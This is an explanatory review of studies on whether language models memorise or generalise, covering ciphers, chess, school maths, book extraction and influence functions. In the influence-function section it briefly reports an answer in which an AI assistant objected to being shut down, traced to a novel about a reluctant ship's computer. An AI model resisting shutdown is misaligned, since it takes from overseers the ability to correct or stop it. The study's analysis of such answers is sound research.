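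Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may need to memorise rare examples (in the counterfactual sense) to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data. Real data often contains many such examples. Suppose 10% of future questions concern groups that have just one training example each, such as rare bird species. A learner that ignores every isolated example as a possible error will do badly on that 10%. It can't memorise only the useful examples either, because a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a good example from a rare group, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, explains. Memorising both is often worthwhile, since a wrong label usually harms only the few cases that resemble it.

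Evidence that a model has memorised something doesn't show that it failed to learn the general pattern. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model may need to have stored two rare things before it can handle a case that combines them. This agrees with Chollet's view that reasoning needs stored pieces. It also means that a model missing one of those pieces may fail on the combined case.

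### How much variety training needs

Raventós and colleagues found that their model switched from a memorised set of regression tasks to a general method once training included enough different tasks. The threshold was about 16,000 tasks when each task had 8 hidden numbers, about 33,000 with 16, and about 66,000 with 32. It roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the model still learned the general method when training covered a rapidly shrinking share of that space. This is good evidence that the number of training tasks doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of possible tasks.

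Extra examples of the same tasks made the model worse at new tasks below the threshold and better above it. Up to a point, larger models also needed more variety before they switched, probably because they had more room to memorise. Bigger models may therefore learn more general skills, as Patel suggests, only if their training data also becomes more varied.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on several families of functions, such as linear functions and sine waves. Given a few input-output pairs, the models identified the right family and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. They predicted poorly when a linear function was combined with a sine wave, unless one of the two clearly dominated. As in the Bayesian account of in-context learning,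 the models used the examples in the prompt to choose among families they had learned in training, but could not use them to form a new one.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what makes a model represent a rule separately from the words it applies to. Li and Webb trained transformers of about 90 million weights to continue patterns. After "lamp river river, stone cloud", the answer is "cloud", because the example repeats its second word (the ABB rule). After "lamp river lamp, stone cloud", it is "stone", because the example repeats its first word (ABA). They then shifted the model's internal activity at the example's last word by the average difference in activity between the two rules, and measured how often the answer switched to fit the other rule (the "flip rate"). A high flip rate means the model represents the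 rule in a form that works for any words.

Variety had a large effect on the flip rate, which was zero with 50 words in the vocabulary, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, going from two rules to ten raised it from 5% to 95%, but the ten rules also used longer patterns, which may explain part of the rise. Models trained on small vocabularies eventually developed the general mechanism too, but only long after they had learned to answer correctly, much as in grokking.

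In Li and Webb's most useful test, some training sets put half the words only in the A position and the other half only in the B position, so a model could succeed by remembering where each word belonged, without learning a rule. Li and Webb then swapped the two groups of words. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while models with much larger vocabularies passed. Both had scored almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal the difference.

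A plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps. On this task at least, whether a model finds the rule depends largely on the variety of the data and not on the transformer's design.

### Whether models can combine what they know

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that knowing the parts is not always enough to combine them. This differs from the world of a hundred operations, where a learner that knows each operation can do any chain of them. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, equivalent to "Ada's mother is Beth" and "Beth was born in Oslo", together with some of the conclusions that follow. The model then had to give new conclusions without writing out steps. Some questions required composition (where was Ada's mother born?)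 and others required comparison (is Ada older than Beth?).

After training far beyond the point of memorisation, the model became almost perfect at drawing new conclusions from facts it had already seen used in other conclusions. The researchers also included some facts that the model learned individually but never saw used in a conclusion. It could compare these facts but could not compose them.

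The difference came from where the network stored its facts. Composition used the lower layers to retrieve Ada's mother and the upper layers to retrieve Beth's birthplace, so the network needed a second copy of the birthplace in the upper layers. Training had never required that copy for the facts kept apart. Comparison retrieved both ages in the lower layers, where all the facts were available. A model can therefore store every fact a task requires and still fail because one is missing from the layer where it is needed. Composition improved when the researchers made the layers share weights.

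Writing out the steps ought to help, because a model that has written "Beth" can then look up her birthplace as a separate question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this kind of written reasoning works when the task changes. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to apply transformations to short strings of letters, either moving each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY, or shifting the letters' positions. The training examples showed each intermediate step. Accuracy was perfect on the combinations of transformations seen in training but fell to about zero on new combinations of the same transformations. Changing the length of the strings or the wording of the prompt also caused errors. A little fine-tuning on a new combination quickly restored accuracy on it.

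Zhao, Tan and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning largely reproduces patterns in the training data. That is a fair description of the models they studied. But those models were trained on only two basic transformations and very few combinations of them, and the experiments on variety suggest that a model is unlikely to learn a general method of combining transformations from so few combinations. A model trained on thousands of combinations might behave differently. The study is stronger evidence that fluent written steps can hide a failure to generalise than that all written reasoning largely reproduces training patterns.

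### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The post-training method may affect how well a model copes with new rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, with reinforcement learning. They started from a Llama model with 11 billion weights, so they controlled only its post-training and did not know everything it had seen before.

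One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the researchers changed the directions from compass points to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

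The title overstates these results. Accuracy of 15% at the card game is still poor, and reinforcement learning worked only after some fine-tuning had taught the model to answer in the required format. Later work also suggests that imitation itself may not be the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ren and colleagues (2026) found supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning when the examples contain high-quality reasoning and the model trains on them several times.

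In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models of about 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated word problems so that they could control every stage of training. They varied the number of arithmetic operations in a problem and the kind of story around it. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when its problems were slightly harder than those the models already solved, but added little when the problems were easy or far too hard. Skills carried over to a new kind of story only if pre-training had included a little of it, around 1% of the data.

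Later training could teach these small models to combine familiar operations into longer solutions, but it needed some relevant exposure during pre-training to build on. A separate dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning gives large models new abilities or mainly makes the abilities they already have more reliable.

### From small models to full-sized ones

A few developers publish all of their training data along with copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can look for similar changes in full-size models. Wen and colleagues used two such model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. They wrote prompts in which a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers. In one, the answers to a series of simple additions and subtractions were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next question was 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, while one that follows the pattern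 gives the next number in the sequence.

The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo3 scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout. When the prompt reversed familiar labels, for example by marking favourable film reviews as "negative", the models made similar jumps between adopting the reversed labels and using the usual ones. The 7-billion-weight version followed shallow patterns more often than the larger one, which generalised more often but still switched back and forth on harder tests.

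The model probably kept both ways of responding and the balance between them shifted, since it is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and then relearned it within 40 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data helps decide which prevails. In a preliminary experiment, they could stabilise the model's behaviour either way by choosing data that favoured one mechanism or the other.

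After the same further training in mathematics, a copy of the model saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while a copy saved at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The sequence seen in small models, from memorising to a lasting general rule, therefore seems too simple for a full-sized model that is learning thousands of things at once.

Small experiments are most useful for showing what can happen. Grokking shows that a network trained by gradient descent can do more than store its examples, and the failure to compose known facts shows that storing the right pieces is not always enough. Small experiments are much less reliable for predicting how frontier models will behave. Li and Webb's models developed the rule-inferring parts of the mechanisms that other researchers had found in large language models, but applied the rule in a different way. Nanda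 and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one network doing one kind of sum, and their measurements apply only to that task.

The task diversity threshold is the hardest result to apply to language models. In the regression experiments, each task is a list of numbers, so researchers can count the tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide the text of the internet into tasks, so nobody can count how many kinds of task a language model has been trained on. A commercial model may be far above the threshold for school arithmetic and well below it for a rare programming language, and researchers have to test that model directly to find out.

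## Familiar tasks with the details changed

Researchers who cannot see a commercial model's training data often compare two versions of the same task. They take a task the model does well, change a detail that should not matter to anyone who knows the procedure, and measure how far accuracy falls. For example, someone who can put words in alphabetical order can also put them in reverse alphabetical order, but a model that has stored only the common version should fail on the other. The researchers need only a reasonable guess about which version is more common in the training data, and they can support it by counting how often each occurs in a public sample of web text.

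### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. If the letters are numbered from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*, and k is the shift, the rule for decoding a letter with number c is

p = (c − k) mod 26

with the count wrapping round from *a* to *z*. The word "stay" shows how it works:

| Shift | "stay" becomes | Decoding the first letter |
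|---|---|---|
| 3 | vwdb | v is 21, and 21 − 3 = 18, which is s |
| 9 | bcjh | b is 1, and 1 − 9 = −8, which wraps to 18 |
| 13 | fgnl | f is 5, and 5 − 13 = −8, which wraps to 18 |

The rule is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some far more than others. Internet forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13 ("rot-13"), Julius Caesar used 3, and tutorials often start with 1.

Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that language models could decode a Caesar cipher with a shift of three or five but would fail with a shift of nine. He argued that if a model had the general algorithm, the size of the shift would make no difference.

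Published measurements already supported most of this. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a hundred ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 shifts, along with the size of the shift and one example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with 3 and 51% with 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift, including 5, which Chollet had named as an easy one. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2.

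GPT-4's wrong answers were still fluent English. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Even with rot-13, its accuracy dropped from 51% to 13% when the right answer was an unlikely string of words. A cipher has one right answer, however unlikely the wording, so McCoy and colleagues attribute both effects to the models' training in predicting likely text.

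In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had models decode seven-letter words written in a shift cipher. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when asked for the answer straight away, but averaged 32% when it decoded the words one letter at a time.

Accuracy at each shift is more informative than the average. Suppose a model counts along the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter, and makes each one-letter move correctly 99% of the time. With a shift of 1 or 25, a seven-letter word takes 7 moves, and the model would get 93% of words right. With a shift of 12 it would need 84 moves and get 43% right, and with 13 it would need 91 moves and get 40% right. GPT-4's accuracy also fell towards the middle of the range and rose again towards 25, but it had a peak at 13, where a model that only counted would do worst. These results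 suggest that GPT-4 had stored knowledge of rot-13 and also used a general procedure, which it carried out unreliably. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. When Prabhakar and colleagues posed the same problem with numbers in place of letters, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could do the arithmetic.

Reasoning models narrowed the gap between common and rare versions of a task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on text encoded by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the more common shift of 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely. It also used far more tokens on the shift of 12, even where its accuracy was the same.

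*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports more recent results for all 25 shifts, using 25 common seven-letter strings for each. With a plain request to reason step by step, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 got 44% right, GPT-4o 80%, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.4%. o3-mini made ten errors in 625 strings, so even if all ten fell on one shift, it still decoded 60% of the strings at that shift. Chollet's claim therefore no longer held for the best models by the time OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025. The claim may already have been out of date when he made it. Even if GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, got every string right at shifts 1, 3 and 13, it would still have scored about 77% on the other 22.

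A high score on every shift does not prove that a model subtracts, because the 25 shifts involve only 25 × 26 = 650 letter pairs, which a language model could easily store.

Ciphers that nobody had solved are a harder test. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how AI engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. It took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

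The same model, GPT-6 Astra, broke a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), a user only asked it to try the unbroken messages on a website. The model picked the most promising one and guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow, written twice. It then found the key by writing software to simulate the machine and search for a key that fitted this guess.

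GPT-6 Astra could not have memorised these solutions, but it could have learned the methods, because historians have described at length how codebreakers attacked Enigma during the war by guessing a likely word and testing keys against it. By the strict definition of a novel task, these ciphers are new cases of an old task, although the model had to choose among methods and build the tools. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less data relevant to them, which would slow down a human codebreaker too.

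### What else can lower the score

When Chollet gave his cipher example, Patel replied, "I think this is true of humans as well." Most adults recite the alphabet backwards slowly and with mistakes, even though they know the order of the letters. Practising one version of a task makes people faster and more accurate at that version, even when they understand the others too. A lower score on the rare version therefore shows that practice affects the model's performance, but not that the model lacks a general procedure.

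The rare version of a task may also be harder in itself. McCoy and colleagues checked for this using sorting tasks. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. With lists of numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as its reverse, while the two orders for numbers are mentioned about equally often. The gap in accuracy therefore followed how common the task was rather than the direction of sorting.

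Scoring whole sentences can make a small difference in accuracy per word look large. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "ay", so that "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy and colleagues invented a variant, Boar Etruscan, that adds "uv" instead. GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan, but a single wrong word made a sentence count as wrong. If a sentence has twelve words and the errors are independent, those scores correspond to about 92% and 84% accuracy per word. Nobody had used Boar Etruscan before, so GPT-4 could not have memorised it and must have applied most of the Pig Latin procedure with a new ending.

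Other drops in accuracy look more like missing knowledge. GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It scored 33% at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but 0% at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar set of tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), using what they called counterfactual tasks, which keep the procedure but change an assumption behind it. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 35 + 47 is 83 rather than 82. In another task, the models had to work out what a Python program would do if Python numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new assumption. GPT-4 and the other models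 of the time consistently did worse on the changed versions, but generally better than chance. A mixture of stored habits and a more general ability would produce this result, but a person working in base 9 in a hurry would get a similar one. With a pencil and enough time, that person would probably get the sums right, so it matters whether models also improve when they can work at length.

o1 did better than GPT-4 on the tasks where the two can be compared. On second-letter acronyms, GPT-4 had scored 3% and o1 scored 99.9%. McCoy and colleagues gave o1 common and rare versions of five tasks, and it did about equally well on both versions of all five. Because a test can't detect a difference when scores are this close to 100%, they made some items harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again clearly better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical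 order. The effect of familiarity had become smaller and appeared only on harder items.

### School problems and longer puzzles

Chollet told Patel that GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, was "a memorization benchmark". In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested a similar claim in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning required. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest models' scores fell only a little. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

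Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model in the study, including o1-preview, and by up to 65% for the weakest.

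Being misled by irrelevant details is a real fault in a model, since useful work is full of them, but it is less clear that the fault is one of memory. Children make the same kind of mistake. When told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is, many primary-school children answer 36. They know how to add, but they have learned to assume that every number in a school problem is there for a reason.

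In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of different sizes with the same rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs take 127 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The researchers asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to write out every move. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, and giving them the algorithm did not help much. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

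Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the scoring treated limits on output length as failures of reasoning. At ten tokens per move, the solution for fifteen discs takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models could produce at most 64,000. Some answers included a statement that the model was stopping because the list was too long. The test also included river-crossing puzzles, some of which had no solution because six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The scoring counted these as failures too. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves, the models he tried could write one.

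The reply is right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but it does not explain why the models also failed with ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens. Occasional wrong moves could account for much of this. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves in 36% of attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time would almost never finish. Few people would get through 1,023 moves on paper without a mistake either, though a careful person would check the work. In practice, a capable system can use a program for a long mechanical calculation, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote its own Enigma software.

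### Chess positions from familiar to strange

Most of these studies compare a common version of a task with a rare one. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, use three levels of familiarity, with 500 positions in each:

- Standard openings, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
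- Positions that arise when each side plays ten random legal moves from the start, and that never occur in the database.
- Boards with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side scattered at random.

Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. A chess engine measured how much the move worsened the player's position, and the researchers counted illegal moves separately. The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, so a model that has learned them should apply them in all positions. The table shows the percentage of moves that were illegal. Unless noted otherwise, the models used their lowest reasoning setting.

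| Model | Standard openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 82 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 28 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 21 | 65 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 17 | 72 |

(The GPT rows use moves written as start and end squares, and the last two rows use standard chess notation. The pattern for the GPT models was the same in both.)

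Newer GPT models improved a great deal on standard openings, but between GPT-4o and GPT-5 they hardly improved on random boards unless they could reason at length. Without that reasoning, even the legal moves they chose on random boards were no better than random legal moves. The required answer format put the move before a short explanation, so a model at its lowest reasoning setting had to choose a move almost immediately. Claude often ignored this format and began by writing out its reasoning. On 200 of the 500 random boards it reached its 1,024-token limit, and most of these answers counted as illegal moves. Excluding them lowers its illegal-move rate on random boards from 72% to 54%.

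The random boards were also harder because the side to move was in check on 54% of them, against 0.4% of the standard openings. A player in check has to deal with the threat, which usually leaves only a few legal moves. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards were made in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others, so its remaining problem was mostly with one rule that rarely applies in openings. Check does not explain the whole effect for the weaker settings. When GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% after random moves to 52% on random boards.

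Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They point out that it cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on standard openings and 65% on random boards, although the model used about five times as many tokens on the random ones. The ratio of the random-board loss to the standard-opening loss grew from about 16 to 25. But this ratio rises whenever the smaller loss shrinks by a larger percentage, even if the larger one falls a lot too. With written reasoning, GPT-5 went from making illegal moves on most random boards to making them on about one in eight. That is hard to explain as better recall, because these positions almost certainly appear in no record of any game. It seems more likely that GPT-5 had a usable but imperfect grasp of the rules and needed to reason in writing to apply it.

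The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody has tested people on the 500 random boards. Strong players depend heavily on familiar groupings of pieces and would probably choose weaker moves on a scattered board. Pleiss and colleagues argue that they would still move legally, and cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts identified checks on simplified boards. When letters replaced the usual piece symbols, the players slowed down but made errors less than 1% of the time. Pleiss and colleagues collected their last results in March 2026, so the study does not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

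### Small changes to programming questions

A researcher can also test for memorisation by changing a question so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A few altered characters may stop a model from recalling a passage it has memorised, whereas a model that relies on the general pattern should get worse gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Learned or Memorized?* to eight open models that write and analyse code, including StarCoder, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

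Djiré and colleagues alter each question in increasingly strong steps and collect three answers at every step. They measure a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in performance from one step to the next. A model that scored 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.3 as the changes grew would have a sensitivity of 0.55, while one that scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would have a sensitivity of 0.2, even though both lose 0.6 in total. The researchers interpret a sudden drop as a sign of memorisation.

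The models' sensitivity differed widely, even at similar sizes. StarCoder's reached 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder's stayed below 0.4 on most of the 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity also varied by task, with values below 0.3 for summarising code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. The models were less sensitive on Defects4J (bugs to repair) than on other repair benchmarks, and their sensitivity was below 0.1 on CVEFixes (security flaws), even though many researchers suspect that these two popular benchmarks had leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising on both.

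The measure cannot establish that alone. If a model does badly on the original question, its score can't fall much further when the wording changes, so low sensitivity can mean that its method is robust or that it fails consistently. High sensitivity can mean, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, that the model knows too little about the subject to cope with any variation. The models they describe all date from 2024 or earlier, and the study compares different families rather than successive versions of the same model, so it gives no evidence on whether newer models are less sensitive. StarCoder's result on APPS is the easiest to interpret, because its developers disclosed that they had included APPS in its training data.

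## Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers who can search a model's training data can look for the documents an answer depends on, instead of inferring memorisation from altered questions. A copied answer should depend heavily on a page that contains it, while one produced by a general method should depend a little on many pages that show the method, whether or not any of them gives the answer.

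### Text that models can repeat word for word

Copying is the easiest kind of dependence to detect. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether each continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

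Larger models copied more, and models of any size copied more when a passage appeared many times in the data. In a sample chosen to include many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share completed by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt, so a short prompt can miss much of what a model has stored. To estimate how many passages a model could complete without having seen them, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Models do not always need exact repetition to memorise text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory, describes work in which models memorised text by combining passages that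 only partly overlapped.

A match between a model's output and a training document has to be long to count as evidence of memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He was criticising a paper from the same year which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counted matches as short as five words, and a fluent model could write "two cups on the table" without having memorised anything. It also pooled matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper accepts that the paper also found some real copying, in runs of hundreds of words.

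Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated how likely a model was to produce the next 50 tokens exactly, by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each one:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, its probability of reproducing the whole passage, p, is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they tested a novel published after the models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage in it had a p more than a trillion times lower than that threshold.

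They tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering between 4% and 96% of the same novel from four commercial models, although most of its experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

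Famous books are widely quoted and copied online, so these results fit the finding that repetition makes a model more likely to copy a text. They are also consistent with the estimates of storage capacity. But they don't explain how a model solves an arithmetic problem whose numbers it has never seen together, because there is no passage for it to copy. A model could also have memorised the template for solving such problems without being able to recite any document it learned the template from.

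### How influence functions work

Influence functions can detect dependence that leaves no matching words. They address a hypothetical question: how would the model's answer change if one training document had counted for slightly more? Researchers could find out exactly by retraining the model for every document, as in the definition of counterfactual memorisation, but they could never afford to. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimate the effect from the finished model instead:

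1. Training has chosen weights θ that make the average loss, the model's error in predicting the training text, as small as possible.
2. Give document x a little more weight in that average. The best θ moves by −H⁻¹∇L(x) per unit of extra weight. Here ∇L(x) is the rate at which the loss on x changes with each weight in the network, and H, the Hessian, is a table of how the average loss curves in every direction.
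3. Work out how this movement changes f, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer: influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x).
4. Repeat this for every document and rank the results.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its training documents are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the loss on each is half the squared distance from w, training settles on their average, 2. We can estimate the effect of adding a second copy of the 3. The Hessian H is 1 and the gradient ∇L for the 3 is 2 − 3 = −1, so w rises by 1 per unit of extra weight on that document. Each document has a weight of 1/3, so a second copy moves w to about 2.33. Retraining on 1, 2, 3 and 3 would give 2.25, so the estimate is slightly too high, but it requires no retraining.

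For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of H has 256 trillion entries, while the two tables have 32 million in total. This approximation let them use the method on models with up to 52 billion weights, though they could still search only a fraction of the training data.

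Larger models drew on documents that were related to the answer more abstractly. One test traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage came from a novel in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that the model was not usually reciting a few of them. However, a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer, a surprisingly superficial limit for a model that otherwise seemed to generalise well.

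Grosse and colleagues point out that in neural networks these estimates are a poor match for the effect of retraining. The estimates describe a small adjustment to the finished model, and would probably miss large reorganisations during training, such as grokking. A document that helped a network learn a general rule early in training could therefore get a low score at the end.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

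*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they solve mathematical problems. The study took two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million documents from their pre-training data (about 2.5 billion tokens) by influence on the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and slopes of lines for both. The models could already do each of these tasks correctly at least 80% of the time.

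The slope of the line through (2, 3) and (5, 15) is the rise divided by the run, (15 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 4. A model that looked up answers would need a training document about these points, or at least one containing the individual steps, while a model that had learned the procedure could rely on the same documents for every pair of points.

The results mostly fitted the second description. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, and this was strongest in the larger model. The researchers found similar but weaker correlations for other reasoning tasks, and hardly any between factual questions. When they tried questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, most of the correlation disappeared. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

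They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found it for only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. Instead, they found documents that explained methods. Those explaining how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in computer code, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. Code was much more common among the influential documents than in the training data as a whole.

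The missing answers are weaker evidence than the correlations, because the sample contained few answers to find. A keyword search of part of the sample found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one, and very little for the slopes and equations. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that documents with the answers might exist in the rest of the training data, which they did not rank. They think this unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the arithmetic steps in the sample did not rank highly. It would also be strange for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract small numbers. In the larger model, however, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, which does not fit the simplest account.

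### Testing the method itself

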